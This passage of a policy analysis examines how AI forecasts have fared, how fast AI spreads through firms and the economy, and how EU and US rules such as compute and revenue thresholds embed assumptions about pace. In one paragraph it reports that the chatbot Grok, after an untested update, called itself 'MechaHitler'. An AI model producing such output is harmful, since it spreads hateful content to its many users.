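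The LEAP experts could have been unlucky, since events with a 10% chance do happen. Forecasters' slow response to Navier–Stokes is harder to excuse. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, still gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium Problem would be solved by the end of the year. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Metaculus users put the date in the 2040s in July and around 2035 just before the announcement. Many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than those dates.

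Some people close to the subject had noticed the change. Scientific American reported that mathematicians had begun to predict that the next Millennium Problem to be solved would be one that experts had previously called centuries beyond their grasp. The night before the Riemann announcement, a dinner companion asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls advising against being sure of such things.

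Afterwards, expectations may have risen too far. Within about a week, the market odds that somebody would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium Problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction.

These results rule out a plateau in mathematics during 2026, but they are weaker evidence against one in work that is harder to check. According to Williams, AI could turn out to solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

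### Breakthroughs that came late

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Both took nearly 40 years. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997.

Missed promises led to funding cuts. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI had achieved little of what its researchers had promised, and Britain cut most of its support. American military funding shrank in the same decade. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply rules written by hand, and fell again when these proved brittle and costly to maintain. Historians call the two slumps AI winters. They are the closest precedent for a plateau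 caused by a collapse in funding, and they suggest that exaggerated forecasts of a breakthrough can help cause such a plateau.

Predictions about self-driving cars missed by less, but more publicly. Ford said in 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel in commercial service in 2021, but it gave up on the plan. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but the company had no robotaxi service until 2025. Yet Waymo, Google's sister company, has carried paying passengers without a driver since 2020. The technology arrived near the promised time in one place, and the predictions were wrong mainly about how soon it would work everywhere. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares capability to a battery that charges faster than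 it discharges, because capability builds up while a rollout clears regulations city by city.

More recent short deadlines have also passed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five famous predictions that have come due and finds one correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It marks four as wrong:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
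- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The site picks the loudest predictions, so its one-in-five figure is a poor guide to forecasts in general. The annual State of AI Report, which makes about ten predictions a year and grades them itself, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses from 2018 to 2025.

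The most detailed short-timeline forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. That date hasn't passed, but the AI Futures Project has graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. *AI 2027* also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, so a prediction of no change would have been closer.

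If progress ran at 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, takeoff would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters have changed their dates faster than legislators can draft a law, pushing them back during 2025 and then bringing them forward again. According to the *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), in early 2026 the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an AI that can fully automate coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, citing METR's faster doubling times.

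### How experts and superforecasters scored

Individual predictions tend to become famous because they were extreme. Surveys and tournaments are a fairer test because the organisers record everyone's answers in advance.

In the largest survey of AI researchers, the forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. When they asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same world, so a ministry that planned around either date would be basing its plans on how the question was worded.

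In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 domain experts and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the first 38 questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
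| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same improvement in language models underlies all four surprises, so they count for less than four independent ones would. The forecasters were too optimistic about clean energy, so they were not simply cautious about technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's members individually did better than a simple formula that continued the existing trend.

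The 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey predicted benchmark results more accurately, as the earlier table shows. They were mostly junior AI professionals who expected very fast progress. But even they greatly underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so accuracy over one year is little help in deciding whose forecasts for 2035 to believe.

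Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, predicted on 14 January 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, most likely between 15 and 40. After METR's 12-hour result for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours. METR's November results, at around 40 hours, are at the top of the January range and well below the revised guess. METR had changed the tasks by then, so the comparison isn't exact, but the original range now looks better than Cotra thought in February.

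Between 20 April and 11 May, LEAP's experts predicted how long a task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Most of the growth that the experts expected by December had therefore happened before the survey closed.

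### Published odds of a plateau

Very few organisations have estimated the probability of a plateau. The clearest estimate comes from *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) by the appliedAI Institute, a German research institute. Its August update gives a 5% chance that AI will improve only marginally over the next 36 months, a 50% chance that recent progress will continue and a 45% chance that it will accelerate. These figures are the institute's own judgments, not survey results. The institute uses AI tools for some of its news monitoring, and its experts review the assessments.

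LEAP's first results seem to imply a much higher figure. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave a 28% chance of slow progress by 2030 and a 23% chance of rapid progress, leaving about half for something in between. Even the slow scenario is some way from a plateau, since AI still becomes a useful assistant.

Calling these numbers probabilities is also a mistake, as the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s…* (2025) points out. The experts estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of events. An expert who answers 28% for slow progress expects 28% of the panel to vote for it, but could also be almost certain that it will lose the vote. The 28% therefore should not be quoted as the odds of a slowdown.

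The 5% probability of a plateau looks low for a three-year period. METR's record of time horizons starts in 2019, so it contains two complete three-year periods, and neither was a plateau. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened in n attempts, gives 1/(n + 2), or 25% here. More specific evidence, such as the data centres now under construction and the unreleased models that METR examined at Anthropic, justifies a much lower figure for the next year but is less informative about 2029.

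### Who gains from a forecast

AI companies need investors, who pay for growth. *The Economist*, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suggested that marketing may partly explain the boldest predictions. Musk promised a million robotaxis ten days before Tesla announced it was raising more than $2 billion. Independent experts are much more cautious than company leaders. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) finds that the vast majority of its forecasts fall far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

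The same companies can also gain from understating progress, because dangerous capabilities attract regulators. Many people in the AI Digest survey guessed too low on Cybench partly because they expected developers to withhold high scores on hacking tests to avoid regulators' attention, but the companies published the scores.

Predictions of a plateau can be self-interested too. When Sutskever told Reuters that pre-training had levelled off, he had just founded a company to pursue other methods. Academics who have argued for years that language models are a dead end have reputations to protect. Forecasters also risk less embarrassment by missing a breakthrough that many others missed than by predicting one that never comes. These incentives do not show that a particular forecast is wrong, and Sutskever was largely right, but they are a reason to give more weight to people who publish their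 probabilities and let others score them.

### How much weight to give experts and trend lines

A regulator who needs to know what AI will be able to do in a year should start from the trend line and ask anyone who disagrees to give a specific reason. In the 2022 tournament, the median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation. That result somewhat overstates how well trend lines predict, because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. Trend lines also miss sudden jumps, such as o3's on FrontierMath, and they can't show when a trend will end.

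Expert opinion is most useful where there is no trend to extend, as with the effect of AI on wages or the date of a particular invention. Combining many forecasts helps. *The knowability of the future*, an analysis of about a million prediction-market contracts, finds that events happened about as often as the market probabilities implied. But good calibration on average can hide errors on one subject, and EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) notes that the study found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. AI capability may well be such an area, given how often forecasters have underestimated it since 2022.

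Replacing the experts with AI doesn't avoid the problem. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents have probably matched skilled human forecasters on one standard test. But when someone asked Claude how likely a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05%.

A median also does not show how far experts disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that LEAP's median forecasts for 2030 on a very hard programming benchmark were low, but that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the problems. For rules about dangerous capabilities, the early end of the range deserves more attention than the middle. LEAP's median expert expects AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all desk work by 2050, if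 it comes this century, but gives a 25% chance that it will come by 2039. An agency that needs ten years to prepare would start in 2040 if it planned around 2050, but it would have to start by 2029 to be ready for such AI in 2039.

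## From capability to economic and social change: how fast AI spreads

Even if AI outperformed most professionals at desk work by 2039, the early date in the experts' forecasts, employers would still have to buy it, learn where it fails and reorganise their offices around it. That could take a few years or several decades. A person can therefore consistently expect AI capability to grow fast and doubt that disruption will be fast.

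Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best-known case for doubting the second. Their essay of April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. They divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages:

- Invention: researchers develop new methods, such as large language models.
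- Innovation: companies turn the methods into products.
- Adoption: a person, team or firm decides to use a product.
- Diffusion: adoption spreads through society, and firms, habits and laws change to make room for it.

Benchmarks mostly measure invention. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam tests knowledge of the law far more than the judgment a lawyer needs to prepare a filing. Narayanan and Kapoor think economic change would be gradual even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because each stage after invention has its own limits on how quickly it can happen.

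### Why safety-critical uses lag

Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 systems used to make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, for example in criminal justice and insurance. Most still use decades-old statistical methods with a few handpicked variables, mainly for safety, because a complex model's failures are hard to find before people rely on it. The hospital software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting the disease from the treatment.

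Learning is also slower when mistakes are harmful. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, as better software allows more driving, which produces better data, but this process has taken over two decades because crashes kill people.

Organisations adapt to new technology slowly even where nobody's life is at risk. Electricity brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once owners had redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. People can also try an AI product much faster than they can change how they work. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

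In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, disputes that caution is so widespread. It points to the chatbot Grok, which went live on a major social network with an untested update and called itself "MechaHitler". The operator took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

Grok is a poor guide to how fast hospitals will adopt AI, because a new medical device may need a regulator's approval and a mistake can end in a lawsuit. But this difference exposes a weakness in using slow diffusion as an argument against new rules. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that regulation often limits how fast AI spreads in high-stakes fields. If a government relaxed those rules because AI was spreading slowly, it would remove one of the causes of the slow spread.

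### Where the two camps now disagree

Interest in the essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor called this "strange", since their thesis doesn't depend on models getting worse or standing still. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will limit the pace of social change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They want researchers to ask how trials could safely become faster, instead of simply accepting the delay.

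The remaining dispute is mainly about recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project expects a self-improvement loop to begin within 2 to 10 years and to produce systems so capable that today's estimates of what AI can't do become irrelevant. According to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article by the two camps in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* team also expects continuous progress, but with a rapid acceleration around the time AI automates AI research. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the "normal" framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, and denies that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work.

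That qualification makes the thesis more defensible but less useful for planning beyond the next few years, because METR has already found that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Kapoor and colleagues reply that such measurements rely on tasks with checkable answers. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The essay *AI is not normal technology* also objects that even if effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that they will continue to. The history of electricity can't settle this, because electricity was never used to design its own replacement.

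### Software as the fast case

The comparison with electricity may also overstate how much AI users have to rebuild. To electrify, a factory owner needed wiring, new motors and often a new building. A programmer can install an AI agent in minutes on a computer that already holds the code, and the agent uses the same files and tools as a person. If this is typical of office work, AI could spread in years instead of decades.

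Programmers took up AI quickly. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 programmers. The study found that AI helped write around a third of new software functions in the United States by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but experienced ones got the productivity gains.

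*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens inside a firm. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before they become part of it. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

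The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, relative to developers whose use had not changed in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46 at the level of use reached by April. About 12% came as soon as a developer started, and the rest built up with use. Output roughly tripled among heavy users but did not increase among light users.

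These results are probably near the upper end of what firms can expect, because the company makes products with AI features and put no limit on how much its staff could spend on the tools. Developers also chose how much to use AI, so high output may partly explain heavy use. He et al. found that developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request nearly doubled in size, though larger changes aren't necessarily more valuable.

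Two details support Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with the old factories. First, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The newer projects also use more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference. Second, the firm had to reorganise because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only 50%.

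| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The company solved its review problem in months by letting AI check AI's work. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out faults that take years to surface. A hospital or an airline might not be allowed to do the same. A law that requires a qualified person to check each decision also limits how fast AI can spread, whether or not its drafters intended this.

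### From more code to more software

A firm can double the number of changes it makes to its code without doubling its output of software that people want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured this gap in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who apparently weren't using AI in the same year were probably using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that complete a task alone.

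| Output | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks in the work that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple version of their model has a single stage, with both inputs equally important at the start:

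Y = (½C^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

Y is finished output, C is the amount of code and H is human effort in reviewing and releasing it. The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. All three quantities start at 1. If code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If code increases tenfold, output rises by 26%, and even unlimited code adds almost nothing more. For output to double, human effort has to rise by at least about 59%, however much code there is.

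This ceiling lasts only as long as people do the later stages. The company that He and colleagues studied raised it by automating much of its reviewing, and newer tools have a larger effect on releases. Autocomplete alone increased releases by 10%, and agents working alongside programmers added another 20%. The ceiling is real, but it would be rash to assume it will stay where it is.

Customers may be the next bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025 in three of four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need time to find them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

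### What national statistics can show

In May, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, Thompson (2026) observed in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and pay were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. These facts count against the claim that AI had already caused mass unemployment. They are much weaker evidence about the next five years, since electricity's gains took decades to appear in the productivity statistics.

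Total output is a particularly poor measure of how far AI has spread during an investment boom. Building a data centre adds to a country's output in the year of construction, even if nobody uses it productively. Output per hour is a better measure, but it changes little when only one occupation changes. If people who do 2% of a country's work became 50% more productive, output per hour would rise by only about 1%. Spread over three years, that rise would be hard to tell apart from ordinary fluctuations. An employment ministry would notice disruption sooner by tracking hiring and pay in the occupations that use AI most.

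### Harms that need no wide adoption

Slow diffusion does not protect against criminals. In a second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their optimism about misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. For example, automated tools have been better than people at finding certain software flaws for years. Anyone could download them, including attackers, and they became a standard part of defence.

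They therefore conclude that governments should mainly invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They recommend AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic biological material. They prefer this to early restrictions on who may build or release powerful models. Nuclear controls work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and the methods for building it are widely known. Freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a restriction would delay access by only months, and a cheaper way to train models could eliminate even that delay. Better defences would still help, regardless of where an attack came from.

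The case for resilience is strong, but slow diffusion makes it harder to achieve. An attacker needs one copy of a model, while thousands of hospitals each have to find the money, test a repair and install it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these same organisations to take years over other changes. They acknowledge part of the problem, noting that resilience needs action from many more people than restriction does and that the American government has done little so far. They also accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. A few months' delay helps most if governments use it to get repairs installed.

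Other harms are already widespread. A review in the online law journal Jotwell points out that the "normal technology" argument doesn't apply to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. Legislators can act on these harms without predicting how capable AI will become or how fast it will spread.

### Four combinations of capability and diffusion

Capability and diffusion can each be fast or slow, and each combination gives regulators a different main problem.

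| | Slow diffusion | Fast diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow capability growth** | Rules written for a disruption that never comes hold up useful products. | Regulators understand the systems but have too many users to supervise, and many workers need help at once. |
| **Fast capability growth** | Attackers get new capabilities before most organisations have defences, and regulators see little ordinary use to learn from. | Rules go out of date before they take effect, while courts, schools and benefit offices deal with the consequences. |

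In the Open Frontier scenario from Britain's Government Office for Science, AI capabilities grow slowly but spread fast. The office expects considerable job losses in this scenario, only a modest economic gain, and security measures that struggle to contain many harms. A government that watched only frontier models would think the pressure to act was easing. It would do better to spend money on inspectors and retraining than on revising technical definitions, because the definitions would stay accurate.

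Regulation can also speed up diffusion where it is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2000 law that made electronic signatures valid across the United States, which helped online commerce grow. In 2016 the American aviation regulator set clear rules for small drones, and registrations rose rapidly.

Different industries can be in different cells of the table at the same time. In programming, AI is already both improving and spreading quickly, while the prediction tools that Narayanan and Kapoor surveyed lag decades behind the best methods. A single review date for both would probably be too late for programming or too early for hospitals to have learned much.

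None of the five British scenarios combines fast capability growth with slow diffusion, the combination that Kapoor and colleagues now expect. In every scenario where AI at least matches most people at most cognitive tasks, adoption scores 4 or 5 out of 5. A health department that wanted to prepare for that combination would have to write its own scenario, in which criminals have the newest models while most hospitals are still deciding whether to buy them.

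## How an assumption about pace enters a rule: thresholds, categories and timetables

People who draft an AI law seldom start by writing down a scenario for how fast AI will advance. Readers have to infer their expectations from the law's numbers, lists and dates. The European Union's AI Act is a good example because it has all three, and legislators have already had to rewrite some of them. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, the Act regulates AI systems based on the risks they pose and general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, based on their capabilities.

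### What a compute threshold stands in for

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning a risk to public health, safety or society that could spread widely. The developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

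Legislators care about capability, which nobody can test before a model exists, but a developer can estimate compute before training starts. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) adds that large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so regulators can see who is preparing one. Scaling laws let them guess roughly how capable the resulting model will be. Only rich companies can afford so much compute, so small firms and ordinary users avoid the paperwork.

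These advantages depend on forecasts. The threshold works as long as more training compute is the main way to make a model more capable, a given amount of compute keeps producing about the same capability, and large amounts of compute stay too expensive for small developers.

### How fast the number goes out of date

Algorithmic progress undermines the second of those forecasts. A common historical estimate is that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of about 23 (2^4.5) in three years. A result that took 10^25 FLOP would then take about 4 × 10^23, somewhat less than Chinchilla used in 2022. Three years have already passed since negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023.

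Newer estimates are faster but much less certain.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute after three years for a result that took 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of Anson Ho's range | 2-fold | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Halving every eight months | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 10^22 |
| MIRI's estimate for catching up | 60-fold | 5 × 10^19 |

Going by Ho's best guess, a developer can now match a 2023 model trained with compute exactly at the EU threshold using a thousandth as much, or about 10^22 FLOP. That is below the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission's 2025 guidelines use as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose.

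Small developers gain less from methods that work well only at large scale, but more from training on a larger model's output, which MIRI's figure includes. Chips also get cheaper. At Epoch AI's rate of 1.49-fold a year, the cost of the same number of operations falls by a factor of 3.3 in three years. Together with the eight-month halving, this would reduce the cost of a result from $50 million in 2023 to less than $700,000 now.

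A plateau at the frontier would not stop this erosion. If the best models stopped improving but methods kept improving, more and more developers could match those models with less compute than the threshold. A fixed threshold continues to mark the same level of capability only if methods stop improving too.

The largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed compute threshold also covers models that are no longer near the frontier. Grok 4's training compute was about 50 times the EU threshold and five times California's. With compute growing fivefold a year, a developer two years behind xAI would still cross the EU threshold.

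Whether the EU should raise or lower its threshold therefore depends on which models it wants to cover. To cover every model as capable as one at the threshold was in 2023, it would have to lower the threshold to about 4 × 10^23. If it wanted to cover only the few largest models, it would have to raise it 125-fold, to about 10^27. After three years, these two thresholds differ by a factor of nearly 3,000.

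The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which supports raising the training-compute threshold as models improve. But an old model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become safer when a better one is released. The Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and the Act cites better algorithms and better hardware as reasons to do so. The threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations in the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

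The threshold has two exceptions. A developer above it can try to show that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, including the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data. The first exception will probably work better, because developers above the threshold have good reason to request it. Developers below the threshold have no reason to come forward, so the Commission or its scientific panel has to notice their models first.

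### When capability comes from somewhere else

Caputo's main objection is that legislators built these thresholds around pre-training, so if gains come from another source, a model can become much more capable without crossing them. Caputo wrote this in early 2025, soon after the reports of a "wall" and the first reasoning models.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so a training-compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the stronger model. A further problem is that compute spent on answering questions doesn't count as training.

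Reinforcement learning has been less of a problem for the Act's compute threshold than Caputo expected. The Act counts the "cumulative" compute used for training, a phrase Caputo thought regulators would have to stretch to cover reasoning models. But reinforcement learning is a form of training and now takes a lot of compute, so counting it together with pretraining keeps the largest reasoning models above the threshold.

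Caputo's argument about whom regulators watch is stronger. The Commission can examine each new OpenAI model and decide whether the rules apply. If frontier models become cheaper to develop, it will have many more developers to examine, including some it does not know about. The Act also regulates "models", while much of the risk may come from agents that combine a model with tools and the ability to act. Caputo recommends more transparency, along with monitoring of data, new methods and the compute used to run models. These measures would stay useful for longer than a single numerical threshold, but regulators would find it much harder to tell which companies they cover.

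In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set an interim threshold of 10^26 FLOP until the Secretary of Commerce could define a better one. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, less than 15 months later, before technical progress could make the threshold obsolete.

### Revenue as a substitute

New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California uses the same figure to decide which developers have the fullest duties under SB 53. Better algorithms don't make a revenue threshold obsolete, and a company's accounts are easier to check than its training runs.

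The test assumes that dangerous models come from companies that already have high revenue. That assumption is safest when progress is slow, because a new company then has time to grow before it reaches the frontier. When progress is fast, investors may pay for a frontier model long before customers do. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that triples every year takes about 25 months to pass $500 million. If the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, it grows more than 50-fold over the same period.

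If progress plateaued, the error would be the opposite. Wider use could keep raising revenue, so more companies would come under the law each year even though their models were no more dangerous than before.

### Lists of high-risk uses

Most of the AI Act regulates systems by their use, not by compute. It lists uses that legislators consider high-risk, and anyone who sells a system for one of them has to meet requirements on accuracy, risk management and other matters. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. The Act also bans some practices, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

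Such a list assumes that people's uses of AI change more slowly than the technology, which is reasonable for much of the list. A tool that ranks job applicants is covered whether it relies on a decades-old formula or a frontier model, so the law still applies when methods change. The list is weakest on uses that nobody foresaw. The Act classifies a system largely by the purpose its provider intends, which works much better for a credit-scoring program than for an agent that can screen applicants, write software and order supplies.

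The European Commission has to check every year whether the lists need changing. Its first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), examined 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, most of them reported in the press. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and about 30% deserved closer study. The Commission identified one likely gap in the bans, for AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

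The member states mostly thought any change would be premature, since many of the rules did not yet apply. One suggested banning AI systems designed to develop or spread malware. The Commission replied that existing laws seemed to cover this, but flagged it for monitoring.

The report's incident data were almost a year old when it appeared on 20 May 2026. With a doubling every 4.3 months, AI's time horizon had by then grown more than sixfold since the last incident in the sample. Waiting for experience before changing a rule makes sense only if AI systems change little from one year to the next.

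Seven weeks after the report, legislators closed the gap by adopting a ban on AI that makes such images. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Legislators could move this fast because they were already negotiating a bill to amend the Act.

### Who can change the rule, and how often

The European Commission can change a few parts of the AI Act by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council of member states objects. The other parts are much harder to update because they need new legislation. The Commission's *Article 112* page gives the review dates.

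| Part of the Act | How it can change | Scheduled review |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Delegated act | When necessary |
| High-risk uses within the eight listed areas | Delegated act | Every year |
| Banned practices | New legislation | Every year |
| The eight areas themselves | New legislation | By August 2028, then every four years |
| The Act as a whole | New legislation | By August 2029, then every four years |

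A four-year review cycle suits slow progress, but even on METR's slowest trend, the time horizon would grow 175-fold between reviews. The Commission can propose amendments before a review is due, but an agency with many other deadlines may wait until then.

The power to add high-risk uses has limits too. A new use must belong to one of the eight areas and be at least as risky as those already listed. A dangerous use outside those areas would have to wait for legislation. The power may not be available yet, since artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* gives its starting date as December 2027.

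California's legislature has tried two ways of updating its AI rules. *SB 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology only recommends updates each year, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. This leaves legislators in control of the law's scope, but it works only if they act on the advice before it goes out of date.

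Drafters can word some rules so that they need fewer updates as technology changes. Under the EU's new ban, a provider whose system could foreseeably produce the forbidden images must have adequate safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that these should match "state-of-the-art measures". When better filters appear, the duty becomes stricter without an amendment. However, a company can't be sure in advance which safeguards an inspector will accept. If AI progress levelled off, a fixed list of safeguards would be clearer and would rarely need updating.

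### Seven years from proposal to full effect

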